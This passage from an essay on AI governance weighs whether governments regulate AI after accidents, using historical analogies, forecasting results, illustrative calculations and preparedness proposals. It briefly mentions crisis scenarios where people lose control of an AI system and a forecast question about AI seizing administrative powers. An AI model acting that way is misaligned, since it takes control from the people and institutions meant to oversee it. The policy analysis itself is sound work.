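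The Cuban Missile Crisis gives some support to the argument that politicians will regulate AI if it endangers them personally. Within a year of the crisis, leaders who could have died in a nuclear war agreed on a hotline and a test ban. But governments first responded to the power of nuclear weapons by building them, and by the time of the test ban the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads between them. Personal danger can make politicians take a technology seriously without making them restrain it. In the model, this argument mainly affects the chance that governments regulate AI without an accident.

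*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay from June 2022, rejects the comparison with COVID-19 for another reason. Most people saw the pandemic as a natural event, whereas a disaster caused by a large technology company would give the public someone to blame. The essay predicts a reaction like the one to September 11, which would waste much effort but also create large new agencies and powers. It cites Three Mile Island as proof that an accident with few or no deaths can cripple an industry.

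The Equifax breach showed that having someone to blame does not guarantee a law. Three Mile Island is also weaker evidence than the essay suggests, because reactor orders were already falling before the accident and the House rejected even a six-month pause. The essay mostly leaves aside whether a government's response would make AI safer. One reader replied that an AI disaster could speed up dangerous development as easily as slow it down, and another warned that Congress might accidentally ban useful safety work.

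None of these arguments settles which past cases to use, but a forecaster can give each group of cases a weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI accidents are equally likely to resemble cases with a response rate of 10% and cases with a rate of 50%. The correct method is to calculate the chance of a binding response within ten years for each group and then average the two results. If the event rate and lag are the same as before, this gives 61%. Using the average response rate of 30% instead gives 72%, which is too high because, if AI accidents belong to the 10% group, one failure to respond will probably be followed by others.

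The weights should also change with experience. If two years pass after the Hugging Face breach without a binding response, the weight on the 10% group should rise from 50% to 64%. The expected response rate would then fall from 30% to 24%.

### What forecasters expect governments to do

The most direct forecasts come from a 2023 workshop. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, reports that about 20 forecasters and AI specialists took part, with five or six answering each question on average. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% otherwise.

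The gap of 20 percentage points may overstate the effect of a catastrophe, because a world in which one happened that soon would probably also have more capable AI and more worried politicians. A catastrophe was also loosely defined, as any disaster that led a senior official from one of five major powers to express public concern. The Grok images arguably qualify. Participants gave an 80% chance of such an event by 2030, which implies a rate of roughly one every four years.

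Participants also gave a 15% chance that by 2026 the United States would require companies to report large training runs. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, five months after Aldred published the forecasts, though there had been no major AI accident. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. To predict both events, a model would have had to include causes of regulation other than accidents, as well as the chance of repeal.

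An essay on Three Mile Island, written for people who work on AI governance, gives probabilities for five lessons:

- Warning shots can influence the public quickly and strongly (95%).
- Earlier discussion, media coverage and attitudes to those responsible matter more than the size of the accident (90%).
- Campaigners are much more likely to succeed as part of a broad coalition (85%).
- The legislative response is likely to be ineffective by default (80%).
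- Confusion about a technology may hide its danger at first, but increase fear once the danger is clear (50%).

These figures express the writer's confidence in general statements, so a forecaster should not use the 80% as the share of laws that fail. The writer spent about 50 hours on the essay and based the numbers more on earlier beliefs than on this one accident. The polls support the first lesson, although approval of nuclear power may already have been falling before the accident. The essay supports the fourth lesson with internal reports that the NRC often failed to inspect plants after its reforms, but the agency's emergency-planning rules are a counterexample.

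Some forecasts of the response to a much larger disaster are more optimistic. In an online discussion, one participant considered a scenario in which AI had unmistakably killed at least a million people in or near the developed world. The participant gave more than a 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and more than a 50% chance that it would stop for a year, but admitted knowing too little to give meaningful probabilities. The other participant did not expect even a one-month pause.

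Larger forecasting projects have mostly been about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. One of the researchers later explained that the more worried group would lower its estimate of catastrophe if a series of increasingly harmful warning shots occurred. That suggests the group expects people to respond, but it does not give a response rate. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters to find questions whose answers would change their views on AI risk. One of the questions was about a warning shot in which AI took over administrative powers.

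Other published numbers are easy to misuse. In early December 2025, forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 1% chance that the United States would enact substantive AI legislation before the year ended. That forecast covered only 26 days and was not conditional on an accident. A prediction market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, gave an 18% chance that one event would make several AI companies put much more effort into alignment, so it was not a forecast of regulation.

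### What preparation changes

Preparation can shorten the lag and improve the content of a response, even if it does not make governments more likely to respond to an accident. The next table uses the invented example again, with 0.5 events a year and a response rate of 30%, and shows the chance that a rule tightening control takes effect within three years.

| Preparation | Lag | Share of responses that tighten control | Chance |
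|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 50% | 11% |
| A bill is ready | 10 months | 50% | 15% |
| An agency can issue emergency orders | 2 months | 50% | 19% |
| A well-designed bill is ready | 10 months | 80% | 23% |

The median enactment lag is ten months for the disasters with a bill already before the legislature, so the second and fourth rows assume that the law takes effect as soon as it is enacted. The last row has the highest chance, even though an agency could act much sooner, because a quick response achieves little if it addresses the wrong problem.

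*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments prepare for the most drastic response by building an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development, before there is enough political support to use it. Governments would need to know where specialised AI chips are and be able to check what companies do with them. Work on monitoring chips could take years, so starting after an accident could be too late.

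Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a way to act without waiting for an accident. An outside body or government agency would build AI forecasting systems with access to each leading company's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one to 12 months, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. This would remove the event rate and much of the lag from the model. But the accuracy of forecasts of such rare disasters is hard to check, and companies would dispute any forecast that restricted them.

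Incident reporting would help officials learn of accidents that companies could otherwise keep private. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system based on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would set out evidence that it did not threaten national security. Anything that weakened this evidence would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency could then coordinate containment, investigate and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness.

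This definition avoids the injury threshold that helped keep the Hugging Face breach outside California's reporting law. But the proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it might also have missed a breach during OpenAI's own tests. Ortega notes that developers could prepare the same evidence for models they use internally.

Officials also need to be able to act on the reports. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and tests 13 of them against a range of scenarios. The researchers judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13 in time. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each item, and describe the results as illustrative.

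Mengesha and colleagues' most practical recommendation is to decide in advance which institution leads in each kind of crisis, and to check whether officials have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 rather than beforehand.

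China can adapt its existing emergency-management system to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes an emergency law that divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The country's cybersecurity standards committee has applied this approach to AI, and in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. This could shorten China's lag, though a plan for containing an emergency does not commit the government to restricting AI afterwards.

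Plans can also fail because planners assume the wrong emergency. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain had not prepared for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible, rather than the few that seem most likely, and revising them as AI changes.
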